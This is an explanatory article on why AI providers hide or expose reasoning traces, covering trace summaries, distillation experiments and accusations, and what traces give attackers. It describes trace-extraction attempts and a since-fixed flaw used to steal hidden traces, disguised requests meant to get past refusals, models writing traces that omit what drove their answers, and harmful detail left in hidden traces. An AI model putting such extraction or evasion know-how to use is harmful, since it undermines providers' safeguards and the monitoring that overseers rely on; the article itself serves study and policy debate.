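# Hiding or exposing AI models' reasoning traces: security against oversight

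## What is a reasoning trace, and who gets to see it?

A reasoning trace is the text that an AI language model writes while it works on a task, before it gives its final answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought. A trace can run to many pages even when the answer takes one line, and it often contains things the answer leaves out, such as discarded attempts, assumptions and remarks about the model's instructions. The company that sells access to the model, known as the provider, has to decide who may read the trace.

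OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the original text of the reasoning trace and offer customers a summary, while DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provides the full text. The case for hiding the trace is that a competitor can train its own model on it, and an attacker can search it for ways around the model's safeguards. The case for exposing it is that users, outside testers and regulators have few other ways to check how a model arrived at an answer or to notice misbehaviour along the way.

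### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A reasoning model writes intermediate results before its answer, so every later token can draw on them, whereas a model that has to answer at once has nowhere to put them. Software then separates this reasoning trace from the answer. In open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the trace is ordinary text between an opening and a closing marker, and LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser* documents a program that splits the text at those markers.

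Companies train this behaviour into models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good solutions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports that this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when the first one failed. On the AIME, an exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with the amount of computation spent on each problem. According to OpenAI's current guide for programmers, traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

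To illustrate the difference between the texts, suppose a user asks whether a train that leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes will get her to a 17:30 meeting that is a ten-minute walk from the station.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | Leaves 14:50. Two hours on is 16:50, another 35 minutes is 17:25. So she makes it with five minutes to spare. No, there is the walk as well, which makes it 17:35. Late, then. Could the two cities be in different time zones? She doesn't say. Assume they aren't. |
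| Trace summary | Adding the journey and the walk to the departure time and comparing the result with the start of the meeting. |
| Answer | No. You would get there at about 17:35, five minutes late. |

The raw trace is the text exactly as the model produced it. The trace summary is a shorter account, usually written by a second model, that the provider shows instead. In this example, the summary is accurate but omits the assumption about time zones. If that assumption is false, the answer is wrong too, and only someone with the raw trace can see where the error came from.

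Real traces also contain details of this kind. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's guide for programmers, prints sample output from a program that asks for the weather in Hangzhou and then in Guangzhou. The trace for the second question includes a remark that the result is the same as for Hangzhou, but the answer gives the forecast without mentioning the match. The results match because the sample program uses a dummy weather tool that returns the same reading for every city. A programmer looking for that fault would find the clue in the trace.

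A reasoning trace is not guaranteed to record what drove the answer. The same computation generates the trace and the answer, and a model can write a plausible account that leaves out the consideration that mattered. Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. It matters most to monitors, the people or models that read traces or actions to detect misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from the material it is allowed to read. It depends on how faithful the trace is and how much of it the monitor sees.

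### Levels of visibility

A provider can do more than publish or withhold. Five arrangements are in use or have been, and most companies combine some of them.

- The raw trace can be public. DeepSeek's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, returns the trace in one field and the answer in another beside it.
- Selected outsiders can read the raw trace under agreed terms, an arrangement known as vetted access. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact the sales team.
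- Customers can get a summary only. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" of this sort, which a programmer has to switch on.
- The provider can return an encrypted reasoning block: the raw trace in unreadable form, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning.
- The customer can get nothing but the answer. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes a service that reports how many reasoning tokens a model used and returns none of the text.

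The token count matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge for the full raw trace, even when they return only a summary. *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide, says that the token count on the bill will not match the text programmers see. They cannot use that text to check the count, so they have to trust it.

DeepSeek's service also has to carry reasoning from one request to the next, and it does so in plain text. When a model has called an outside tool, such as a search engine or a calendar, the customer's software must send the earlier trace back, or DeepSeek's API will reject the request. The mechanism works just as well without encryption, so providers that encrypt traces do so to keep them secret.

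### Six kinds of reader

Users want to know whether to believe an answer, and a trace lets them look for the step where the model misread the question. Developers who build products on a provider's model want to find faults, and Google advises them to study the thought summaries when a response is unexpected. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, often before release, and check traces for signs of intent that don't appear in the final output. Regulators may need a record they can audit, especially after something has gone wrong.

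Competitors and attackers have other uses for the same text. A competitor can use it for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A later section discusses how much the trace adds to what the student would learn from the answers alone. An attacker wants harmful help from the model or confidential material that passes through it, and the trace may contain both. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), a guide to the company's open models, warns that a raw trace can include harmful content and can reveal information the operator did not mean to disclose, such as rules in its instructions to the model.

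A provider cannot easily tell these six kinds of reader apart. A competitor can open an ordinary customer account, and a chemistry student's request may look like one from someone who intends harm. Anything the provider shows to every user therefore reaches all six. OpenAI may require organisations to verify their identity before they can get even summaries of the reasoning from its latest models.

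One response is graduated access, in which each group of readers gets what it needs. The 2025 essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues for full traces for businesses that use AI in critical applications, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable records for regulators. It also sees a problem with relying on summaries, because outsiders had no tools for assessing how closely a summary follows its trace.

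### From o1 to hidden by default

OpenAI set the pattern when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It published complete traces for a handful of sample problems and said that customers would not see any others. ChatGPT users got a summary written by a model, while developers who paid for o1 through the API got no summary.

OpenAI named three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It elaborated only on the last. OpenAI argued that a faithful and legible trace lets it "read the mind" of the model and might one day expose attempts to manipulate a user. Because this requires the model to write freely, the company said it would not train the model to make its trace comply with company policies or please users. The resulting trace may contain objectionable text, which the company did not want to show users. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding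 the trace had disadvantages, and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

The argument has a gap, because a company could leave the trace untrained to keep it honest and still publish it with a warning. The conclusion depends on a separate wish to keep unpoliced text away from users. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* gives a stronger link between keeping the trace honest and hiding it. It attributes to OpenAI a fear that disclosure would create an incentive to clean up the trace in training, which could teach a model to stop writing its worst ideas down. A later section examines the evidence on whether public display has that effect.

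The announcement mentioned competitive advantage but did not explain it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on launch day, Simon Willison (2024), who builds software on language models, interpreted this as a wish to keep rivals from training on reasoning work that OpenAI had paid for. He was "not at all happy" with the policy, objecting to paying for tokens he could not see and to losing key details of how a model had handled a complex prompt.

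Within days, users who tried to find out more received warnings. PC Gamer, drawing on reporting by Ars Technica, described emails that told users to "halt this activity" and threatened to cut off their access to the reasoning models. One user said that just including the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt triggered a warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, received a policy warning after instructing the model *not* to tell him anything about its reasoning trace. The filter seems to have reacted to the phrase regardless of the request. The warnings were an early attempt to stop what is now called trace extraction, which means getting a provider's system to reveal a raw trace it is meant to hide.

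DeepSeek took the opposite course. A preview of its R1 model, limited to 50 messages a day on the web, already displayed its reasoning steps, unlike o1 (*Reasoning Revealed*). The full release followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on a par with o1, published the model under the permissive MIT licence and told customers they could use its outputs for distillation. Its API documentation invited them to "view, display, and distill" the trace. The visible trace proved popular, and according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* it put pressure on Western companies to show theirs. OpenAI meanwhile accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to build R1, the kind of copying that gives companies a commercial motive to hide traces.

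For a few months the pressure seemed to work. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its full trace visible, and the 2025 essay ranked Anthropic's policy as the most transparent of those it compared. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, the Claude 4 models released that May returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text, instead of the readable full trace that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned. The change was slight at first, because Anthropic summarised only the longest traces, about one in twenty, and showed the rest in full. Google also replaced the raw thoughts of its Gemini models with summaries in 2025.

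Anthropic has since gradually reduced what developers see by default. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, they received a summary whose first few lines were more detailed, which helped those who were adjusting their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview dropped the detailed opening. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. Anthropic says that summaries are meant to prevent misuse, while the empty field mainly saves time because the answer can begin to appear sooner.

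### What providers show now

By late 2026 the large closed providers had converged on similar practices. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, last updated on 23 November 2026, describes much the same arrangement for Grok 4.7 as OpenAI and Anthropic have for their models. (SpaceXSI is the name Elon Musk's xAI now uses in its documentation.) The table summarizes each company's practice from its own documentation, except for Qwen3, where the source is the LightLLM guide. Google's guide covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series but not Gemini 4.

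| Company and models | Most that a customer can read | What arrives if the customer changes no setting | Encrypted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Summary | No reasoning text | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | Summary | Empty field | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 3 and 2.5 | Summary | Answer only | Yes, though not with every Gemini 2.5 response |
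| SpaceXSI (xAI), Grok 4.7 | Summary | Summary, in the company's sample request | Yes |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Raw trace | Raw trace | No |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open weights) | Raw trace, for whoever runs the model | Depends on whoever runs the model | Not needed |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (open weights), from LightLLM | Raw trace, for whoever runs the model | Depends on whoever runs the model | Not needed |

These companies' defaults differ less than the table's first column might suggest. By default, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give developers no account of the reasoning, but all three provide a summary on request. The format of Google's newer interface, which is still in testing, requires an encrypted signature on every step of reasoning but makes the readable summary optional, according to the version of Google's *Gemini thinking* written for that interface.

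Summaries also vary in content. In a sample from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers in six words. The summary is many times longer and describes a plan to answer directly, with perhaps a hint of the city's charm. Anthropic's sample, for a question about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, is a few terse lines of arithmetic that a reader can check. A developer who has seen one provider's summaries cannot assume that another's will be useful for the same purpose.

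For long tasks in which a model uses many tools, Anthropic also lets developers display progress updates while keeping the reasoning hidden. Some recent Claude models write these short notes between steps to show the person watching what they have just found and will do next. Even then, the customer receives a summary of each note rather than the original.

Closed providers now also guard against attempts to obtain the trace. Anthropic tells developers to read the summary instead of asking a model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because several of its current models may refuse. These refusals are labelled "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI discards encrypted blocks that appear in the wrong place, such as a request from another organisation, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

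### Why open weights rule out hiding

None of these controls is available for a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour. Once a company publishes them, anyone with adequate hardware can run the model on their own machine and see the trace appear token by token before the answer. The text doesn't pass through a server where the developer could withhold it or replace it with a summary.

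This means DeepSeek gives up less by showing its traces than it seems to. Even if the company removed them from its API, a competitor could still generate them by running the published model. Publishing a model also exposes only that model's traces. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and its raw traces but hides those of its GPT-6 models, and someone who studies gpt-oss learns nothing directly about the GPT-6 models.

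With open weights, whoever deploys the model decides whether end users see its reasoning traces. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss sees every raw trace and can still hide them from its customers, as OpenAI recommends. OpenAI says the traces are available so that those who run the model can use them for analysis and safety research. They are also necessary for tool use, since the model can call a tool in the middle of a trace. OpenAI recommends hiding them from end users because they can contain harmful content and expose private instructions. It does not cite competitive advantage, which was one of its three considerations in 2024.

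## How much does the full trace help a competitor copy a model?

OpenAI hid o1's traces partly to protect its competitive advantage. That reason justifies secrecy only if a competitor learns more from the full trace than from the answers and summaries any customer can buy. In tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, models trained on full traces mostly scored about eight to ten percentage points higher than models trained on summaries. Two academic studies suggest that a capable competitor can recover much of that difference by using another model to fill in what the summary leaves out.

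### How distillation works

The competitor sends the teacher model a large set of questions, such as maths problems or programming tasks, and stores each question with the teacher's response. It then trains the student model to reproduce those responses one token at a time. At each position, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more probable. The competitor can do this without the teacher's weights.

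The quantity that training tries to reduce is called the loss. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −log p, which is zero when the student was certain of the token and grows as p falls. Call the question q and the tokens of the answer a₁ to aₙ. Training on answers alone minimises this sum over the answer's n tokens, where the vertical bar means "given":

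L(answer) = −Σ log p(aⱼ | q, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

If the competitor also has the trace, with tokens r₁ to rₘ, it places the trace before the answer and trains on both:

L(trace and answer) = −Σ log p(rᵢ | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) − Σ log p(aⱼ | q, r, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

At Cornell Tech, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) use this second loss to train student models in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. The first sum in the loss adds m predictions that train the student to write out its own reasoning. The second sum covers the same answer tokens as before, but the student now predicts them with the reasoning already in its context.

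The earlier example of the train and the 17:30 meeting shows the difference in quantity. For simplicity, each word or clock time in the table counts as one token.

| Text the student trains on | Tokens before the answer | Answer tokens | Predictions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Summary and answer | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Raw trace and answer | 49 | 11 | 60 |

The extra predictions are also easier to learn from. A student trained only on the answer has to predict "17:35" straight from the question. Suppose it gives that token a probability of 2 percent, for a loss of 3.9 (using natural logarithms). Training will make "17:35" more likely after this question, which helps little with the next timetable problem. A student trained on the full trace predicts "17:35" after text stating that the train arrives at 17:25 and that there is still a walk to add, so it might give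 the token a probability of 90 percent, for a loss of 0.1. It learns mostly from the small steps that lead to the answer, and those steps recur in other problems.

Real traces are much longer. Those of DeepSeek-R1 average about 6,100 tokens on the questions that Zhang and colleagues used. They found that a typical summary from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, is about 590 tokens, roughly a quarter as long as the hidden trace. They worked out the hidden trace's length from the token count on OpenAI's bill.

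However, a token count overstates the advantage, because many tokens in a trace are filler that any language model could predict, and others belong to abandoned attempts. Measuring how much the trace helps requires an experiment that trains otherwise identical student models on different versions of the same teacher's output.

### What the companies measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) compares a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 with one trained on summaries. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software. The student trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. The student with full traces therefore failed on about 20 percent of the tasks instead of 28 percent, nearly a third fewer.

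OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, presented in November, describes an experiment in cybersecurity. The teacher model was of the same class as GPT-6 Astra and worked on programming and defensive security tasks, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that customers see and another copy on the full traces. It then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another test of cyber ability.

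The results depended on the reasoning budget, the amount of text the student model could write on a task. The largest budget was about 520,000 tokens and the small one about 16,000.

| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full traces (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, largest budget | 26.2 | 36.0 | +9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget | 30.6 | 38.4 | +7.8 |
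| ExploitBench, small budget | 18.0 | 13.6 | −4.4 |
| ExploitBench, largest budget, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | +6.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | +11.8 |

The reversal at the small budget may occur because a student model trained on long traces tends to write long traces itself, and could use up the budget before it reaches a solution. If so, the full trace mainly helps a competitor that can afford long reasoning. Many attackers would pay for that reasoning to find and exploit software flaws.

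None of these comparisons shows how much the student gained from its teacher overall, because that requires its score before distillation. If the student in Anthropic's test had started at 70 percent, summaries would have added less than two points, and almost the whole gain would have required the full traces. If it had started at 40 percent, summaries would have delivered nearly four-fifths of the gain, and hiding the traces would have prevented only about a fifth. 日本時事新聞's account of the OpenAI experiment also omits the student's starting score.

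On SEC-bench Pro, the score of the student trained on summaries rose from 1.5 to 30.6 percent during reinforcement learning. This gain of 29 points is more than three times the advantage that full traces still gave at the end. Withholding the traces lowered the student's final score but did not prevent a large improvement.

### Rebuilding the missing reasoning

OpenAI's comparison may also underestimate how much summaries help a competitor. As 日本時事新聞 describes the experiment, one student model was trained on the unaltered summaries. A summary is a poor example for a student model to imitate because it describes the work without showing it in full. A competitor would do better to use the summary as clues for writing out a full solution.

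Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility. They collected traces from an open model, summarized each one, and trained a helper model to reconstruct the detailed trace from the question, answer and summary. Given the output of a different model, the one being copied, the helper writes a trace that leads to that model's answer, whether or not the model reasoned that way. They also tested a stricter version in which the helper sees only the question and answer.

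To compare rebuilt traces with real ones, they first used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and treated its visible traces as if they were secret. The two students, a Qwen model with seven billion weights and a Llama model with eight billion, each learned from about 10,000 examples. The helper in the results below learned from the traces of a much weaker open model, since a real competitor would not have one trained on the secret traces. MATH500 contains competition maths problems, and JEEBench also covers physics and chemistry.

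| What the student learned from | Qwen, MATH500 (%) | Qwen, JEEBench (%) | Llama, MATH500 (%) | Llama, JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score before distillation) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers alone | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries and answers | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
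| Real traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

The companies' figures leave out the first row, which affects how to interpret the others. Training on answers alone made Qwen worse at both tests. Real traces raised its JEEBench score by 15.4 points to 43.7, and rebuilt traces raised it by 8.0 points to 36.3, about half as much. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless write that Qwen trained on rebuilt traces "matches" the JEEBench score it reached with real ones. For Llama, rebuilt traces gave just under half the benefit of real ones on MATH500 but slightly more on JEEBench.

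Even these results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The helper's training data came from a small, weak open model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. That model's traces probably resemble R1's more than an unrelated model's would, which makes R1 an easy target.

GPT-5.4 mini, the commercial teacher in the study, had no such connection. Llama scored 42.1 percent on MATH500 before any training. Training on summaries and answers cut that to 16.4 percent, while training on rebuilt traces raised it to 52.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 36-point gap between the two trained versions, but the gain over the untrained model was about 10 points. With the weaker helper, Qwen's JEEBench score rose by only 3.3 points, from 28.3 to 31.6.

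The study's stronger helper, which was trained on R1's traces, brought Qwen to 43.7 percent on JEEBench. Qwen reached the same score by training on R1's public traces, without any help from GPT-5.4 mini. Llama did better with R1's traces than with the rebuilt ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, and expect their method to matter more when the hidden model is much stronger than the open ones. Hiding a trace therefore protects little if the traces of an equally good open model are public.

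Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini for this method cost only $173. Qwen's MATH500 score kept rising as the number of responses grew, from 67.0 percent with 5,000 to 80.8 percent with 15,000. But Llama's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell after training on R1's traces, whether real or rebuilt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that maths-style reasoning does not suit the test. The evidence about hiding traces is therefore stronger for mathematics than for coding, which competitors most want to copy.

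### Why further training narrows the gap

A competitor will probably keep training its student model after the student has learned to imitate the teacher. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies tested students too soon, straight after distillation. When they trained a range of models on the same maths questions, reinforcement learning alone produced higher accuracy than distillation alone in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced the highest accuracy.

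Their explanation depends on the difference between a model's accuracy and what it can solve in many attempts. A student model that solves a problem once in fifty tries has an accuracy of 2 percent on that problem, but an 87 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. Reinforcement learning needs those occasional successes to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation makes a student's attempts more varied, so it solves more problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those rare successes reliable. On this account, the copied reasoning only has to help the student succeed occasionally, and an approximate trace can do that nearly as well as the original.

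The first test used open models, so the real traces were available for comparison. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and the student was a Llama model with three billion. A weak model, not specially trained for the job, expanded the teacher's summaries into full traces. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than the one trained on real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well on the harder problems, and both beat a student that had skipped distillation.

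Javaheri and colleagues also extracted real traces from two commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and again found that expanded summaries worked about as well as the real traces. They had no real traces from Gemini Flash 3.6 because Google had already closed the flaw. They reported the findings to all three companies before publishing.

OpenAI's experiment also included reinforcement learning, yet full traces kept an advantage of eight to ten points. This could be because OpenAI's student learned from summaries that nobody had expanded and received only light reinforcement learning. The difference in tasks could also explain it. The answer to a maths problem often sets out the whole derivation, so a reader without the trace still sees most of the useful work. A security task may involve hours of searching and failed attempts that barely show in the result, and a summary may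 drop exactly the parts that a student needs. Javaheri and colleagues used only maths problems and gave reinforcement learning only to students with at most three billion weights. They expect their result to carry over to long programming tasks, but they have not shown that it does.

An experiment that expanded the summaries in OpenAI's setting and then applied full reinforcement learning would settle much of the disagreement. Until someone runs it, the advantage of eight to ten points probably reflects how much full traces help a competitor that makes no special effort with the summaries. In mathematics, a competitor that does make the effort seems to lose little or nothing by having only the summaries.

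### What competitors stand accused of taking

American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distillation since R1 appeared. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Javaheri and colleagues say the allegations against DeepSeek were later rebutted, citing DeepSeek's own article on R1 in *Nature*, and then revived in 2026.

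The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had gone through resellers who run large networks of accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
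|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks |

These are large numbers for training data. Zhang and colleagues improved their student models with 10,000 examples, and DeepSeek's share, though under one percent of the total, is fifteen times that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, notes that what a student model learns depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power the copier has for training.

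Much of the activity would have been useful without any hidden trace. MiniMax, which accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges, wanted to see how Claude writes code and uses tools, both of which are visible to customers. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and could then use the grades to train its own model through reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude explain how it might have reached a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek a reconstructed trace written by Claude itself. Anthropic describes an attempt to extract and reconstruct the actual traces only in Moonshot's case, late in the campaign.

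Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. The announcement describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. OpenAI likewise offered no hard evidence when it blamed people linked to Moonshot for a separate campaign in September, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

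On 8 September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI backed the accusation in a joint advisory. It accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the advisory documents campaigns against smaller commercial models as well as the most capable ones.

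*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials replied in talks with the United States that distillation is a standard technique. The accusers largely agree. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI is among the companies that offer customers tools for it, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The dispute is about permission, as distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic also says that the accounts involved were fraudulent.

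Opinions differ more about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason these models have closed part of the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The experiments weakly support the second view. Distillation helped most when followed by reinforcement learning, which requires a company to have its own engineers, computing power and training tasks. Both kinds of training contribute to the resulting model's performance, and no published experiment separates their effects at the scale of a leading Chinese model.

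### Public protection or commercial interest?

The companies' main public argument against distillation is that the copy may lack the original model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and responses on the provider's servers, and a competitor that collects responses does not obtain them. Others are refusals that the provider trains into the model. The copy learns these only if the collected text contains refusals, and a competitor gathering solutions to coding problems has no reason to keep any. The copy may then be able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without having been trained to refuse. If the competitor publishes the copy's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

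OpenAI's experiment supports part of this argument. The teacher model worked only on permitted programming and defensive tasks, yet the student trained on its full traces became better at exploiting software flaws. A provider therefore cannot rely on refusing dangerous requests to keep dangerous skills from spreading, because a student can learn them from traces of harmless work.

The claim about missing safeguards is harder to test. Anthropic said in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and by October it said that such models had in practice lacked proportionate ones, citing Zhipu, a Chinese developer it accused of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro scores do not show whether a distilled model refuses harmful requests. A proper test would compare its refusals with those of an equally capable model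 trained without copying. Both would lack safeguards unless the developer added them, so weak safeguards result mostly from the developer's choices. Distillation adds to the danger by giving a careless developer a capable model sooner or more cheaply.

The companies' own statements show their commercial interest. In a February memo to US lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Anthropic complained that competitors could gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Such complaints can be fair, because a company that pays for expensive research loses something when a rival sells the result, whatever the rival's safety record.

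OpenAI's priorities are clearer from its usage policies than from its public arguments. According to 日本時事新聞, the revised policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbid customers from using OpenAI's models or outputs to create a substitute for its models. The ban covers writing training data, grading answers and selecting examples. It applies to any such substitute, however good the competitor's safeguards are.

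Anthropic also connects distillation to US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which it supports. It says that distillation lets Chinese companies make progress that observers mistake for proof that the restrictions have failed. It argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so copying is a reason to keep the restrictions. The experiments on reinforcement learning lend this some support, since a copier that wants the best results must still do the most computing-intensive part of the training. But the aim here is to preserve an American lead, and that aim would remain even if Chinese developers matched every American safeguard.

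A policy narrower than hiding every trace could partly serve the safety purpose. Javaheri and colleagues cite a safeguard that stops Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries and reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy the model's cyber skills. OpenAI found that skills spread from permitted work, which gives it a reason to also hide traces in neighbouring fields such as programming. That finding is a weaker reason to hide the reasoning behind a train timetable or a contract summary, which the closed providers also hide.

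Hiding traces benefits the public most when a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can. Otherwise, anyone who wants a capable model without safeguards can start from published weights and public traces, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the hidden trace of a comparable model would add little. Closed providers hide traces in both cases, and the stronger explanation for much of this secrecy is that they don't want to give competitors something valuable.

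## What do traces give an attacker?

Providers may also have a security reason to hide traces. A raw trace can contain harmful details the model generated before refusing a request, its reasons for refusing, and private data or hidden instructions it repeated while reasoning. Researchers have found harmful details and private data in the traces of many open models, often when the final answers contained neither. It is harder to establish how much an attacker gains from seeing the reasons for a refusal.

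An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack can question the model and read the traces from their own conversation. To get private data, an attacker needs a trace that draws on information they have no right to see, such as another patient's record that a hospital has given to the model.

### Harmful detail behind a refusal

A reasoning model may start solving a problem before it considers whether it should. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek R1 model that was asked about breaking into the United Nations' computer networks. In its trace, the model went through several possible ways in before noting that this would be illegal, and its answer was a one-line refusal. In milder cases, the model recognized the problem early and spent the rest of the trace on a safer version of the request, so the trace contained only general information.

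To measure the difference, Zhou and colleagues sent R1 harmful requests and had another model, GPT-4o, judge each trace and answer separately by the same criteria. In the first three tests below, a trace or answer counted as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the request.

| Type of request | Number of requests | Safe answers (%) | Safe traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of regulations and company policies | 5,694 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
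| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 500 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| Requests disguised to get past refusals | 810 | 33.2 | 18.9 |

In the test with the code tool, the gap of 10.7 points means at least a fifth of safe answers followed an unsafe trace. For breaches of regulations and policies, the minimum share is about 6 percent. The figures for disguised requests are less certain, because the paper also gives a success rate for these attacks that implies only 26 percent of answers were safe.

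R1 gave unsafe answers to more than 92 percent of the requests for help with cyberattacks, so an attacker hardly needed its trace. Hiding traces gives more protection when a model usually refuses harmful requests.

Some closed models fit that description better, and at least one of them also writes harmful detail in its hidden trace. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered a trace from Claude Opus 4.8 through a flaw that providers have since fixed. The trace, from a request about car theft, described weaknesses that thieves exploit, while the answer contained mostly advice for manufacturers. This is a single example, from a request designed to produce a harmless answer, so it doesn't show how often such traces occur.

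Panfilov and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Developers train models to keep harmful information out of answers, but may leave the traces alone for the sake of monitoring, as OpenAI said it would with o1.

### The reasons for a refusal

When models without a reasoning trace refuse a request, they usually do so at once and with little explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 usually decides in its trace whether to comply. It refuses if the trace includes a safety concern and a conclusion that the request is unacceptable, and complies if the concern is absent or dismissed.

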